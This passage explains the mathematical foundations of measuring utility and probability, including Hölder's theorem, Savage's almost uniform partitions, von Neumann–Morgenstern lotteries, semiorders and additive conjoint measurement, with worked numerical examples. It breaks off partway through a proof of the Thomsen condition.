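Other lists of axioms lead to the same result. *Strength of preference and cardinal utility* (Köbberling, 2006) offers simpler and more general foundations. *Ordinal Utility Differences* (Baccelli, 2023) presents Köbberling's theorem with two conditions in place of sign reversal. The first is that all null changes tie. The second is that if ab ≽ cb, then ad ≽ cd for every d, so changing the starting point never alters which of two destinations is the greater improvement.

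### Why differences behave like rods

To apply Hölder's theorem, we treat all improvements that tie as a single rod. To join rods p and q, we find options a, b and c such that ab has size p and bc has size q, and take ac as the joined rod. There may be many such triples, for example one among homes and another among vehicles, and concatenation guarantees that ac has the same size in each.

We also need shorter rods to join whenever longer ones do. Suppose that ab and bc are adjacent, and that p and q are no larger than ab and bc respectively. Solvability gives an option y such that yb has size p, and an option x such that bx has size q. These two improvements share b, so they join. Axiom 4 has to work from both ends because b is the end of the first improvement and the start of the second.

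The grouping of joins doesn't matter, because ab, bc and cd always add up to ad. Regularity also holds. If ab is larger than p, solvability gives an x such that ax has size p, and the remainder xb fills the gap exactly, although Hölder's theorem requires only something that fits into the gap.

Sign reversal provides a kind of subtraction, which we need to show that joining preserves strict inequalities. Let ab ≻ a′b′ and bc ≽ b′c′, and suppose for contradiction that a′c′ ≽ ac. Reversing the second comparison gives c′b′ ≽ cb. Joining a′c′ ≽ ac with c′b′ ≽ cb then gives a′b′ ≽ ab, which contradicts the first comparison. So ac ≻ a′c′. In particular, adding an improvement always makes the total larger.

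If n copies of p fall short of ab, we can lay them end to end upwards from b without reaching a. They form a standard sequence between b and a, so by the Archimedean axiom only finitely many can fit. Since the counts are finite, the convergence proof for rods gives every improvement a positive number φ with φ(ac) = φ(ab) + φ(bc).

To get from improvements to options, set φ(aa) = 0 and φ(ba) = −φ(ab), and choose any option z as the zero. Let v(a) = φ(az). Since the change from z to a consists of the change from z to b followed by the change from b to a,

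v(a) = φ(az) = φ(ab) + φ(bz) = φ(ab) + v(b).

Therefore φ(ab) = v(a) − v(b), and the numbers φ have the same order as the changes themselves, which gives the representation we wanted.

Hölder's theorem leaves the unit of φ open, and we could have chosen a different z, so any other acceptable function has the form αv + β with α > 0. The longest rod was a possible exception in the previous section, but the greatest improvement causes no such trouble here, because solvability lets us split it exactly into smaller improvements, unless all improvements are the same size.

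*Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (2026), which deals with decisions where the probabilities are unclear, applies the theorem separately to several groups of comparisons, or "cells", giving each cell its own scale. Comparing changes in different cells then gives all the scales a common unit, but each keeps its own arbitrary zero.

The scale v is unique up to its zero and unit only once we have chosen to represent the judgements by differences. The ratios of w = eᵛ would represent the same judgements. Baccelli and Mongin therefore call a function like v "relatively cardinal", and they doubt that decision theory will ever produce anything stronger. Measures of length have the same limitation, so it is not peculiar to preferences.

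### Finding the value of £650

Suppose that the value of £x to a certain person is √x. We don't know this, and neither does the person, who can only compare improvements. We take the improvement from £0 to £100 as the unit and ask what amount would make a further improvement from £100 equally great. The answer is £400, because

√400 − √100 = 10 = √100 − √0.

The next answer is £900. So £0, £100, £400 and £900 form a standard sequence, although the gaps are £100, £300 and £500. With v(£0) = 0 and v(£100) = 1, the value of £650 is between 2 and 3.

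To halve the unit, we ask for the amount that divides the improvement from £0 to £100 into two equal parts, which is £25. Repeating this smaller step gives £0, £25, £100, £225, £400, £625 and £900. Since £650 lies between the fifth step (£625) and the sixth (£900), its value is between 2.5 and 3.

Finding a tenth of the unit takes some trial and error, since repeated halving never produces it. If we try the improvement from £0 to £2, ten such steps take us to £200, so the step is too large. Ten steps the size of the improvement from £0 to £1 take us through £1, £4, £9 and so on to exactly £100. If we continue, the 25th step ends at £625 and the 26th at £676.

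| Step | Size relative to the unit | Nearest marks around £650 | Value of £650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 to £100 | 1 | £400 and £900 | between 2 and 3 |
| £0 to £25 | 1/2 | £625 and £900 | between 2.5 and 3 |
| £0 to £1 | 1/10 | £625 and £676 | between 2.5 and 2.6 |
| £0 to £0.01 | 1/100 | £645.16 and £650.25 | between 2.54 and 2.55 |

The ranges narrow towards √650/10, or about 2.5495. The last row is an idealisation, since nobody could give 255 reliable answers about steps of a penny's worth. But even the first few rows restrict the value of £650 more than a ranking of the amounts could, since that ranking would allow any value between those of £400 and £900.

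The proof by Suppes and Winet reaches the same number using only midpoints. Halving the improvement from £0 to £650 twice puts the end of its first quarter at about £40.63. Halving the unit five times divides it into thirty-seconds. Twenty of these end at £39.06 and twenty-one at £43.07, so a quarter of the improvement is between 20/32 and 21/32 of the unit. The whole improvement is four times as large, so it is between 2.5 and 2.625 units. Unlike the standard sequences, this method needs no amount above £650.

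The example also shows that the values may not be unique when solvability fails. If £0, £100, £400 and £900 are the only amounts available, all five axioms hold and counting gives them the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. Adding £650 to the list violates solvability. The improvement from £650 to £900 is smaller than the one from £0 to £100, but the list has no amount between £0 and £100 that would let us mark off an equal improvement within that range. Numbers can still represent the person's judgements, but the value of £650 is no longer fixed. It must exceed 2.5, because the improvement from £400 to £650 is greater than the one from £650 to £900, but any number between 2.5 and 3 fits every comparison.

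### How much a plain ranking already settles

The economist Paul Samuelson objected to the concatenation axiom in 1938, calling it an "arbitrary restriction" that he saw no a priori reason for a person's preferences to obey. Baccelli replies that every ranking of options already settles some comparisons of differences, and that these comparisons obey the axiom.

Anyone who prefers more money to less must count the improvement from £0 to £900 as greater than the improvement from £100 to £400, because the first range contains the second. This holds for every function that represents the ranking of the amounts. Every improvement also exceeds every change for the worse. Baccelli proves that the comparisons we can infer in these ways satisfy sign reversal, concatenation and the Archimedean axiom, and that they fail to be a weak order only because they are incomplete.

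A ranking of options does not determine which of two improvements is greater when one starts at or above the point where the other ends, or when they partly overlap. For example, it does not determine whether the improvement from £0 to £100 is greater than the one from £100 to £400. Four options a, b, c and d can be ranked without ties in 24 ways, and 8 of these rankings leave the order of ab and cd undecided.

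This answers the objection that concatenation is foreign to ordinary preferences, but it does not guarantee that people will obey the axiom when they judge the undecided cases. Suppose that the studio, the flat and the house are all better than the car, the scooter and the bicycle. The ranking of these six things then does not determine how any improvement in housing compares with any improvement in transport. Someone could judge each step in housing to be greater than the matching step in transport, but judge the whole improvement in housing to be smaller than the whole improvement in transport. Completeness alone would therefore not guarantee concatenation, which remains a substantive assumption about the additional judgements.

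### Introspection or choice

Many economists objected to the judgements themselves. R. G. D. Allen, commenting on Lange in 1935, argued that no choice could express them, so the only evidence would be introspection or asking people about their experiences. Someone who chooses coffee over tea shows that they prefer coffee, but not how strongly.

Baccelli and Mongin separate two claims in this objection, that preferences only rank options and that choices reveal only this ranking. Lange and his followers rejected the first but kept the second, so they had to rely on introspection to compare differences in preference. Suppes and Winet were willing to defend introspection in some fields, such as welfare economics, and pointed out that their theorem does not depend on where the comparisons come from. But they also looked for choices that would reveal differences in preference.

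One of their proposals compares improvements by how much money a person would pay for them. Suppose Jones owns y and v, and would rather have x than y and u than v. If he would pay at least as much to replace y with x as to replace v with u, the first improvement is at least as great as the second. The method assumes that Jones will pay more for a greater improvement, but not that value is proportional to money. Baccelli and Mongin note that it also requires that his ranking of sums of money not depend on which goods he holds, and that some sum match each improvement exactly.

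The other proposal is an exchange. A housewife who has received a toaster and a waxer may trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she trades the toaster, the improvement from toaster to waffle iron is presumably at least as great as the one from waxer to blender. As Suppes and Winet acknowledge, however, we can also describe her as choosing the waffle iron and the waxer over the toaster and the blender. If the value of a pair is the sum of the values of its members, this choice implies

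v(waffle iron) + v(waxer) ≥ v(toaster) + v(blender),

which we can rearrange into a comparison of the two improvements. If some appliances are more useful together than apart, the inference fails. Suppes and Winet thought that their experiment could test this assumption.

Few people would voluntarily choose either exchange when both would leave them worse off. An experimenter could force the choice, or, as Baccelli and Mongin suggest, we could observe the reverse exchanges, which are both improvements, and apply sign reversal. They consider exchange the most promising source of choice data on differences. In a 1965 survey, however, Luce and Suppes knew of no experiment that had tried either this method or the one with money.

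How often a person chooses one option over another is a less promising measure of the difference in value between them. The statistician Leonard Savage imagined a boy who wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, leaning slightly towards the pony, and between the pony and a better bicycle, leaning slightly towards the bicycle. Offered the two bicycles, he takes the better one without hesitation. If choice frequencies measured differences in value, two very small differences would have to add up to a large one.

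Choices between lotteries avoid this difficulty, and under expected utility they give differences that add up. But Baccelli and Mongin deny that these differences must represent strength of preference. The axioms for lotteries are about preferences under risk, so the numbers may reflect a person's attitude to risk instead. This argument also seems to count against the method they favour. If an exchange of appliances is a choice between pairs, it reveals strength of preference only if we assume that values add.

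Another answer to Allen is to derive strength of preference from ordinary preferences, so that nobody has to judge differences. The person who compared salaries and holidays ranked only jobs, yet the answers gave equal steps in salary. Wakker (1988), in *Derived strengths of preference relations on coordinates*, defines such relations for each attribute and restates several known conditions as the requirement that the derived strengths do not contradict each other. They would contradict each other if a different gauge, such as pension contributions, made one of those salary steps larger than another.

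Köbberling shows that earlier derivations of cardinal utility are corollaries of her theorem on differences. Choices must first supply a consistent ranking of differences, which the theorem then turns into numbers. Allen's objection concerns only the first step. Derived strengths of preference answer it as far as evidence is concerned, because every observation is an ordinary preference.

A difference derived from choices may not be the one a person would report on reflection. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2006) investigated this empirically in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference* by comparing people's direct judgements about money with their choices under risk.

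## Nearly equal steps: Savage's partitions and utility from lotteries

The standard sequences so far have required exact ties, either between copies of a rod or between improvements that a person judges equally great. In practice, a reported tie may only mean that the person cannot see the difference. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) showed how to measure without exact ties. He started from a person's ranking of events by how probable they seem, and divided the world into many pieces of nearly equal probability. Counting the pieces gives numerical probabilities, which can then be used to measure utility.

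### Ranking events by bets

Suppose we offer someone a prize if it rains tomorrow, or the same prize if the home team wins. If they choose to bet on rain, then rain is at least as probable to them as a home win. Write this as B ≽ C, where B is rain and C is a home win. Savage assumes that the choice does not depend on which prize is at stake. His axioms imply that ≽ is a weak order on events, that no event ranks below the impossible event ∅, and that the certain event S ranks above it. They also imply that

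B ≽ C exactly when B ∪ D ≽ C ∪ D

for any event D that overlaps neither B nor C. Here B ∪ D is the event that at least one of B and D happens. Savage compares D to a consolation prize. If the person will also win whenever D happens, that gives them no reason to switch their bet from B to C.

Joining events that do not overlap is like laying rods end to end, and comparisons add up in the same way. If B ≽ B′ and C ≽ C′, then B ∪ C ≽ B′ ∪ C′, as long as B does not overlap C and B′ does not overlap C′. But we cannot copy an event, and no union of events can be more probable than S. To get equal steps, we would have to divide S into equally probable pieces. Ten tosses of a coin that the person firmly believes to be fair would do this, because all 1,024 sequences would be equally probable. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti assumed that such divisions exist. Savage regarded a perfectly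 fair coin as a considerable idealisation, and looked for an assumption that would be easier to accept.

### Almost uniform partitions

A partition of S is a list of events of which exactly one must happen. Savage calls a partition into n pieces almost uniform if, for every r below n, no union of r pieces is more probable than any union of r + 1 pieces. The person never has to judge two pieces equally probable.

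For example, suppose there are 100 pieces and the person's probabilities will turn out to be 0.0099 for half of them and 0.0101 for the other half. The hardest test comes near the middle. The 49 largest pieces have a total probability of 49 × 0.0101 = 0.4949, and the 50 smallest have 50 × 0.0099 = 0.4950, so the partition narrowly passes.

If we treat the pieces as equal, we estimate the probability of any r of them as r/100. For up to 50 pieces, the error is largest when all r are of the same kind. It is then 0.0001r, which is 0.001 for 10 pieces and 0.005 for 50. Beyond 50 pieces, we have to include some of the other kind, and the largest possible error is 0.0001(100 − r), which falls to zero at 100 pieces.

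A similar limit applies to every almost uniform partition. Let P be any probability measure that respects the person's ranking. The r + 1 smallest pieces cannot have a total above (r + 1)/n, because they are no larger than average, and the r largest pieces cannot exceed them. Likewise, the r smallest pieces have at least the total of the r − 1 largest, which is at least (r − 1)/n. Therefore

(r − 1)/n ≤ P(any r pieces) ≤ (r + 1)/n.

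The error is never more than 1/n, however many pieces we count, but only because the condition becomes stricter as n grows. With 1,000 pieces, half of them 1 per cent too small and half 1 per cent too large, 50 large pieces (0.0505) would outweigh 51 small ones (0.05049), and the partition would fail the condition. In such a partition, each piece can be off by only about a tenth of a per cent.

### Counting the pieces that fit into an event

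For each n, choose one almost uniform partition into n pieces. Let k(B,n) be the largest number of pieces whose union is not more probable than B. Some k(B,n) pieces are together at most as probable as B, but any k(B,n) + 1 pieces are together more probable than B. We want to show that k(B,n)/n converges as n grows, and that the limit is an additive probability.

We begin with how the counts add. Let B and C be events that do not overlap, and write b for k(B,n) and c for k(C,n). The b smallest pieces are at most as probable as B. Any c − 1 pieces are at most as probable as the c smallest, and so at most as probable as C. If we put the b smallest pieces together with c − 1 others, their union is therefore at most as probable as B ∪ C. (There are always enough other pieces, since otherwise B ∪ C would be more probable than S.) In the other direction, we can divide any b + c + 2 pieces into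 b + 1 pieces, which are more probable than B, and c + 1 pieces, which are more probable than C. Hence

b + c − 1 ≤ k(B ∪ C, n) ≤ b + c + 1.

The count for the union differs from the sum of the counts by at most 1, no matter how fine the partition is. Savage writes b + c − 2 on the left because he lets the partition vary from one count to another.

To show convergence, we measure the pieces of a partition into m pieces using a much finer partition into N pieces. Each event X gets the score k(X,N)/N. More probable events never get lower scores, S gets a score of 1, and the score of the union of two disjoint events is within 1/N of the sum of their scores. The scores of the m coarse pieces therefore behave like probabilities, apart from errors that total at most 2m/N. By the averaging argument above, any r coarse pieces together have a score between (r − 1)/m and (r + 1)/m, apart from that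 error.

Now B is at least as probable as some k(B,m) coarse pieces, and less probable than any k(B,m) + 1 of them. So

[k(B,m) − 1]/m − 2m/N ≤ k(B,N)/N ≤ [k(B,m) + 2]/m + 2m/N.

If m is fixed and N grows, all the ratios k(B,N)/N eventually stay within a band only slightly wider than 3/m. We can make this band as narrow as we like by choosing m large enough, so the ratios must converge. As in the exact counting of Hölder's theorem, a coarse measurement limits how far any finer one can differ from it.

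Define P(B) as the limit. If we divide the inequality for b and c by n, the discrepancy of 1 becomes 1/n and disappears in the limit, which gives P(B ∪ C) = P(B) + P(C). Since k(S,n) = n, we also have P(S) = 1. Any other probability measure that respects the ranking must satisfy

[k(B,n) − 1]/n ≤ P(B) ≤ [k(B,n) + 2]/n

for every n, so there is only one such measure.

Suppose that B has a probability of one third, and that half the pieces in each partition are slightly too small and half slightly too large:

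| Number of pieces n | Probabilities of the pieces | k(B,n) | k(B,n)/n | Range that the count guarantees for P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 and 0.11 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.0099 and 0.0101 | 33 | 0.33 | 0.32 to 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.000999 and 0.001001 | 333 | 0.333 | 0.332 to 0.335 |

Someone making these measurements sees only the last three columns. The table includes the probabilities of the pieces so that we can check the counts.

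### How P6 supplies the partitions

The proof needs almost uniform partitions with as many pieces as we like. They come from Savage's sixth postulate, P6 (small-event continuity). In its version for events, if B ≺ C, we can divide S into finitely many pieces such that B together with any one of them is still less probable than C.

Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, derive the Archimedean axiom from P6. Let B be the impossible event and C any more probable event. By P6, S can be divided into a finite number n of pieces, each less probable than C. If there were n non-overlapping events at least as probable as C, their union would be more probable than S, which is impossible. A standard sequence of non-overlapping events, each as probable as C, therefore has fewer than n members.

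Dividing a heap of gravel among ten buckets with only a balance shows how P6 leads to almost uniform partitions. If we always put the next stone into the lightest bucket, no two buckets will differ by more than the weight of the heaviest stone. If the whole heap weighs at least 110 times as much as that stone, every bucket will weigh at least ten times as much as the stone. For any r from one to nine, one set of r buckets then outweighs another by at most nine times the weight of the heaviest stone. This is less than the weight of any bucket, so r buckets never outweigh r + 1.

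Wakker (1981), in *Agreeing Probability Measures for Comparative Probability Structures*, gives essentially this proof for events. We first split S into n(n + 1) events, all more probable than the impossible event, and let X be the least probable of them. P6 permits this because it ensures that we can divide any such event into parts that are each less probable than the whole. P6 also gives us "stones" that are each less probable than X, which we distribute among n groups as before. Savage's own proof uses an infinite process to divide an event into two almost equal halves, so unlike Wakker's, it needs infinite unions of events to be events too.

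Savage defends P6 with a coin that need not be fair. If you would rather bet on C than on B, he argues, you could choose a coin and a number of tosses so that you would still rather bet on C than on the union of B and any one sequence of heads and tails. For example, if you are sure that neither side has more than a 60 per cent chance on any toss, whatever came before, then no sequence of 20 tosses has a probability above 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004. P6 is logically stronger than de Finetti's assumption of equal partitions, but Savage found it easier to accept because it doesn't require anyone to believe that all the sequences are equally probable.

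P6 is also stronger than the Archimedean axiom and, unlike it, structural. The six faces of a fair die have probabilities, and there is no infinite sequence of faces that could violate the Archimedean axiom. But P6 fails if the die is the only source of uncertainty, because we cannot divide S into events that are all less probable than a single face. Abdellaoui and Wakker therefore replace P6 with the Archimedean axiom and a form of solvability, which together cover some finite cases, including bets on the die with two prizes. Solvability also restores exact ties. When events are divisible, they can use it to divide S into equally probable events and one less probable remainder, which simplifies the counting.

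### Ties that the numbers create

If B is more probable than C, then k(B,n) ≥ k(C,n) for every n, so P(B) ≥ P(C). But P(B) and P(C) may be equal in the limit, and almost uniform partitions do not prevent this.

Wakker gives an example that we can picture as a spinner that stops somewhere on a scale from 0 to 1. Events are finite collections of intervals with suitable endpoints. We rank them by total length and break ties in favour of the event with more of its length in the first half of the scale, so the first half is more probable than the second, although P gives each of them ½. The tie-breaker is like the drops of paint on the rods in the discussion of Hölder's theorem. For every n, we can divide the scale into n pieces that are exactly equally probable, by pairing each interval in the first half with a matching one in the second half. The Archimedean axiom also holds.

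P6 excludes this ranking. Let B be the second half of the scale and C the first. Any finite partition contains a piece that adds length to B, and B with that piece added is longer than C, and so more probable. In general, P6 ensures that P(B) > P(C) for any events B and C with B ≻ C.

Some of Savage's predecessors would have rejected P6 for this reason. The mathematician B. O. Koopman held that a possible event is always more probable than an impossible one, even if both have numerical probability zero. Savage discusses a marksman who fires at a wall. A particular point on the bullet might hit a particular line on the wall, so Koopman would rank that event above the bullet hitting nothing. Savage replies that points and lines are idealisations of small dots and narrow bands. The dot has a positive probability of hitting the band, and he considers the treatment of the limiting case a matter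 of taste. This is a fair defence of P6 as a convention, but Koopman's ranking is still coherent.

### Probability as a ruler for utility

Once we have probabilities, we can measure the utility of an outcome by asking what chance of something better is worth as much. Return to the person who ranks a city flat above a suburban house above a cottage. Let L(p) be a lottery that gives the flat with probability p and the cottage otherwise. If the person is indifferent between the house and L(⅓), we set

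U(flat) = 1, U(house) = ⅓, U(cottage) = 0.

The gauge is the difference in utility between the flat and the cottage. Each time we move one hundredth of the probability from the cottage to the flat, we take a step on the utility scale equal to one hundredth of that difference.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had already axiomatised this method in the 1940s, for lotteries whose probabilities are given. Write pf + (1 − p)h for a lottery that leads to f with probability p and to h otherwise, where f and h may themselves be lotteries. A common modern version of the axioms has three conditions:

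1. The relation ≽ is a weak order on lotteries.
2. For any p above 0 and below 1, f ≽ g exactly when pf + (1 − p)h ≽ pg + (1 − p)h (substitution).
3. If f ≻ g ≻ h, then there are probabilities α and β, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that αf + (1 − α)h ≻ g ≻ βf + (1 − β)h (continuity).

By substitution, L(p) is better than L(q) whenever p > q. L(p) is worse than the house at p = 0 and better at p = 1. Let p\* be the point where this changes, so that L(p) is worse than the house for every p below p\* and better for every p above it. Suppose L(p\*) were better than the house. By continuity, some mixture βL(p\*) + (1 − β)·cottage would also be better than the house. But this mixture is L(βp\*), and βp\* is below p\*, so it must be worse than the house, which is a contradiction. The same argument, using a mixture with the flat, shows that L(p\*) cannot be worse than the house. So L(p\*) is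 exactly as good as the house, and U(house) = p\*.

Now take any lottery that gives outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. By substitution, we can replace each xᵢ with a lottery that gives the flat with probability U(xᵢ) and the cottage otherwise. The whole lottery is then as good as a single chance of the flat, equal to

p₁U(x₁) + … + pₙU(xₙ).

The person prefers a higher chance of the flat, so they rank lotteries by this expected utility. To measure outcomes better than the flat or worse than the cottage, we use a wider pair of endpoints, then rescale so that the flat and the cottage keep the values 1 and 0. We chose only those two values freely, so U is an interval scale.

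Savage derives substitution and the existence of the exact tie from his own axioms, then follows von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof. Abdellaoui and Wakker consider this a detour. They replace outcomes with bets on events directly, so they don't need an event for every probability between 0 and 1. Later constructions measure utility without any known probabilities.

We can also measure utility with an almost uniform partition, again without relying on ties. Suppose that the person prefers the house to a bet that yields the flat if one of 32 chosen pieces out of 100 occurs, but prefers a bet on 35 pieces to the house. Any 32 pieces have a probability of at least 0.31, and any 35 pieces at most 0.36, so these two strict preferences imply that the utility of the house is between 0.31 and 0.36.

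### Two conditions called Archimedean

Many authors call the continuity condition Archimedean too. To see why, let x = U(f) − U(g) be what the person gains from getting f instead of g, and let y = U(g) − U(h) be what they lose from getting h. Set α = n/(n + 1). The lottery αf + (1 − α)h then offers n chances of gaining x against one chance of losing y, so it is better than g exactly when

nx > y.

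This is the Archimedean property of the real numbers, with odds of n to 1 in place of n copies. Continuity implies that such an n exists, however small the gain and however large the loss. The half of the condition involving β implies the same with gain and loss exchanged. Like the axiom about standard sequences, continuity is necessary for a real-valued scale.

The axiom about standard sequences concerns equal steps and uses numbers only to count them. Continuity requires no equal steps, but it applies to lotteries, whose probabilities are already numbers and so already have the Archimedean property. Continuity then ensures that no difference in utility is infinitely large or small on the scale these probabilities provide. It also helps to produce the exact tie at p\*, because every probability between 0 and 1 is available as a mixture. With standard sequences, the ties have to come from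 solvability.

Continuity is easiest to doubt when one outcome is terrible. If someone prefers £10 to £5, and £5 to death, continuity implies that they would give up a certain £5 for a lottery between £10 and death, provided the chance of death is small enough. Anyone who refuses the lottery at every positive chance of death violates the axiom. But no finite series of refusals can prove a violation, since a person who refuses at one in a million might accept at one in a trillion.

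Savage's full version of P6 has a similar implication. It applies to acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. Suppose act g is worse than act h, and pick any outcome, however good or bad. We can then divide S into finitely many pieces such that g remains worse than h if we substitute that outcome on any one piece, in either act. Each piece must be improbable enough that the substitution doesn't reverse the preference, which would be impossible if the new outcome were infinitely bad. The version for events concerns only bets on a fixed prize, so it does not restrict how bad an outcome can be.

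### Steps from strict preferences alone

Savage's idea also works for differences in preference. For this purpose, Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky proposed approximate standard sequences, which use only clear-cut inequalities. One way to make such a sequence is to adapt Savage's condition by choosing options a₀, a₁, …, aₙ in rising order so that any r consecutive steps make a smaller improvement than any r + 1 consecutive steps.

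For the person whose value of £x is √x, the amounts £0, £110, £390, £910, £1,590 and £2,510 meet the condition. For example, the improvement from £0 to £110 is smaller than the one from £110 to £910, which covers two steps. If we treat the five steps as equal, we place £390 at 0.4 of the way in value from £0 to £2,510. Its true position is 0.394, and the other amounts are all off by less than 0.01.

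In general, the position of aₖ differs from k/n of the way by less than the largest step. Any two runs of r steps, where r is below n, differ by less than the largest step, because the longest such run is shorter than the shortest one with an adjacent step added. If the steps are arranged in a circle, a run of k steps can begin anywhere. A run that passes the starting point equals the total minus a run of n − k steps, as does the first run, so all the runs of k steps still differ from the first one by less than the largest step. Their average is exactly k/n of the total, so the first run is also within the largest step of k/n of the total. The largest step is smaller than any two adjacent steps combined, so it is less than 1/50 of the total when n = 100.

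### When indifference is not transitive

Approximate sequences matter most when people fail to notice small differences, as the coffee drinker did with single grains of sugar, and indifference is no longer transitive. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, axiomatised preferences of this kind. In the simplest case, a semiorder is a relation for which some function v satisfies

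x ≻ y exactly when v(x) > v(y) + 1,

where 1 is the threshold of discrimination, the largest difference that the person fails to notice. Luce's theory also lets the threshold vary along the scale. For a finite set of options on which no option is better than itself, such a v exists exactly when two conditions hold. If a ≻ b and c ≻ d, then a ≻ d or c ≻ b. And if a ≻ b and b ≻ c, then every option d satisfies a ≻ d or d ≻ c.

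Thresholds undermine an ordinary standard sequence because the "equal" steps may not be equal. In *Extensive Measurement in Semiorders*, which dates from 1967, Krantz (2022) raises this problem for supposed replicas of an object when the comparison method is insensitive. Suppose we aim for steps of 10 units, and the person accepts any step between 9 and 11 as a match. After 20 steps, the sequence could have reached anywhere from 180 to 220. If the errors are random and independent, they partly cancel, and the total error grows only with the square root of the number of steps. But if the person always accepts the first step that seems large enough, the errors all go in the same direction.

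Strict comparisons do not accumulate error in this way, because each one implies a true difference in value, but their resolution is limited. To confirm that r + 1 steps are more than r steps, the person must notice a difference of about one step. Once the steps are smaller than the threshold, direct comparisons can no longer verify the sequence, so the limit argument cannot be taken further.

Indirect comparisons can sometimes reveal differences that direct ones miss. Suppose that the coffee drinker likes sugar and notices a difference only if it exceeds 50 grains. Cups with 100 and 101 grains taste the same. But a cup with 151 grains tastes sweeter than the one with 100 and not noticeably sweeter than the one with 101, so we can infer that the cup with 101 grains is sweeter than the one with 100. When the strict judgements form a semiorder, such inferences yield a weak order, and with enough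 cups to compare, this order can distinguish cups whose difference is much too small to taste. The method assumes that the threshold never fluctuates, which is unrealistic, since judgements close to a threshold tend to change from one trial to the next.

Another solution is to calibrate one good scale and compare everything with it. Suppes (2006), in *Transitive indistinguishability and approximate measurement with standard finite ratio-scale representations*, treats rulers and sets of standard weights in this way. The measurements are only approximate, but indistinguishability is transitive if we count two objects as indistinguishable when they fall between the same two neighbouring marks.

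## Trading one attribute against another

Ranking differences and choosing between lotteries demand more of a person than ranking ordinary options. When each option has two attributes, ranking the options is enough to produce equal steps, as in the example of salaries and holidays. Measurement theorists call the general theory additive conjoint measurement, because it measures both attributes together and adds the results. Luce and the statistician John Tukey published axioms for it in 1964, a few years after the economist Gérard Debreu reached a similar result from topological assumptions.

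According to Luce and Suppes, perhaps nothing did more than these two theorems to persuade psychologists that measurement need not work as it does for rods. Luce explained in *A "Fundamental" Axiomatization of Multiplicative Power Relations Among Three Variables* that the construction relies on a trade-off between the attributes. The axioms include no operation for laying salaries end to end.

Write (a, p) for a job with salary a and leave p. We want an additive representation, which consists of a function v₁ for salaries and a function v₂ for leave such that

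(a, p) ≽ (b, q) exactly when v₁(a) + v₂(p) ≥ v₁(b) + v₂(q).

The ranking must cover jobs that differ in both attributes, because only these comparisons reveal trade-offs. *The Conjoint Measurement Problem* (Johnston, 1966) gives an example without such comparisons. If several voters rank the same candidates, we can treat voters and candidates as two attributes. But we cannot infer from the rankings whether one voter likes candidate x more than another voter likes candidate y, so the order is incomplete and the theory does not apply.

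### Equal steps from a fixed gauge

Suppose that a person values a job at the square root of its salary in thousands of pounds, plus one tenth of its days of leave. We don't know this, and can only ask which jobs are better. We choose 20 and 30 days as the gauge, and ask what salary with 20 days would be as good as £16,000 with 30 days. The answer is £25,000, because √25 + 2 = √16 + 3. Using each answer in the next question gives

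(25, 20) ∼ (16, 30),

(36, 20) ∼ (25, 30),

(49, 20) ∼ (36, 30),

(64, 20) ∼ (49, 30).

Each step up in salary makes up for the same loss of leave, so the salaries £16,000, £25,000, £36,000, £49,000 and £64,000 are equally spaced in value in any additive representation. In pounds, the steps grow from £9,000 to £15,000.

We can also use two salaries to measure leave. Since (16, 30) ∼ (25, 20) and (16, 40) ∼ (25, 30), 20, 30 and 40 days of leave are equally spaced in value. Luce and Tukey built both sequences together, as a "dual standard sequence" in which one step up in salary always makes up for one step down in leave.

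To place a salary that falls between two marks, we use a smaller gauge. Let v₁(16) = 0, and let the step from £16,000 to £25,000 be the unit. The smaller gauges below all start from 20 days:

| Extra leave in the gauge | Steps from £16,000 to £25,000 | Nearest marks around £30,000 | Value of £30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1 | £25,000 and £36,000 | between 1 and 2 |
| 5 days | 2 | £25,000 and £30,250 | between 1 and 1.5 |
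| 1 day | 10 | £29,160 and £30,250 | between 1.4 and 1.5 |
| 0.1 days | 100 | £29,921 and £30,030 | between 1.47 and 1.48 |

The ranges converge to √30 − 4, about 1.477. We measure each smaller step by counting how many fit into the unit, so we never need to assume that one day of leave is worth a tenth of ten days.

### Why independence is not enough

The method assumes that the value of a job is the sum of separate values for its salary and its leave. This additivity implies independence, which means that the ranking of salaries does not depend on the amount of leave, and the ranking of amounts of leave does not depend on the salary. For example, v₂(p) cancels when we compare two salaries with the same leave p. Preferences over meals often violate independence. Someone may prefer red wine to white with steak, but white to red with fish.

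If we draw a curve for each amount of leave, showing how good a job is at each salary, independence requires that the curves never cross. Luce and Suppes point out that if this were enough for additivity, we could turn any set of non-crossing curves into parallel straight lines by rescaling the axes.

Imagine a second person who ranks nine jobs by these scores:

| Leave | £16,000 | £25,000 | £36,000 |
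|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 30 days | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 40 days | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The scores rise along every row and down every column, so independence holds. But a long holiday is worth more to this person when they can afford to travel. With 20 and 30 days as the gauge, salaries of £16,000, £25,000 and £36,000 are equally spaced, as before. They are no longer equally spaced when the gauge is 30 and 40 days. The step from £16,000 to £25,000 still matches the gauge, because (25, 30) and (16, 40) both score 2, but the step from £25,000 to £36,000 does not, because (36, 30) scores 3 and (25, 40) scores 4.

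No other choice of numbers can remove the conflict, because it comes from the ranking itself. An additive representation would have to make v₁(36) − v₁(25) equal to v₁(25) − v₁(16) to fit the first gauge, and less than it to fit the second.

### The Thomsen condition and double cancellation

For the first person, (36, 30) and (25, 40) are equally good, so the grid of equal steps in salary and leave closes. The general requirement is the Thomsen condition, which comes from a branch of geometry called the theory of webs. For any salaries a, b and c and amounts of leave x, y and z,

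if (a, z) ∼ (c, y) and (c, x) ∼ (b, z), then (a, x) ∼ (b, y).

To see that additivity implies it, write the two ties as equations:

v₁(a) + v₂(z) = v₁(c) + v₂(y),

v₁(c) + v₂(x) = v₁(b) + v₂(z).

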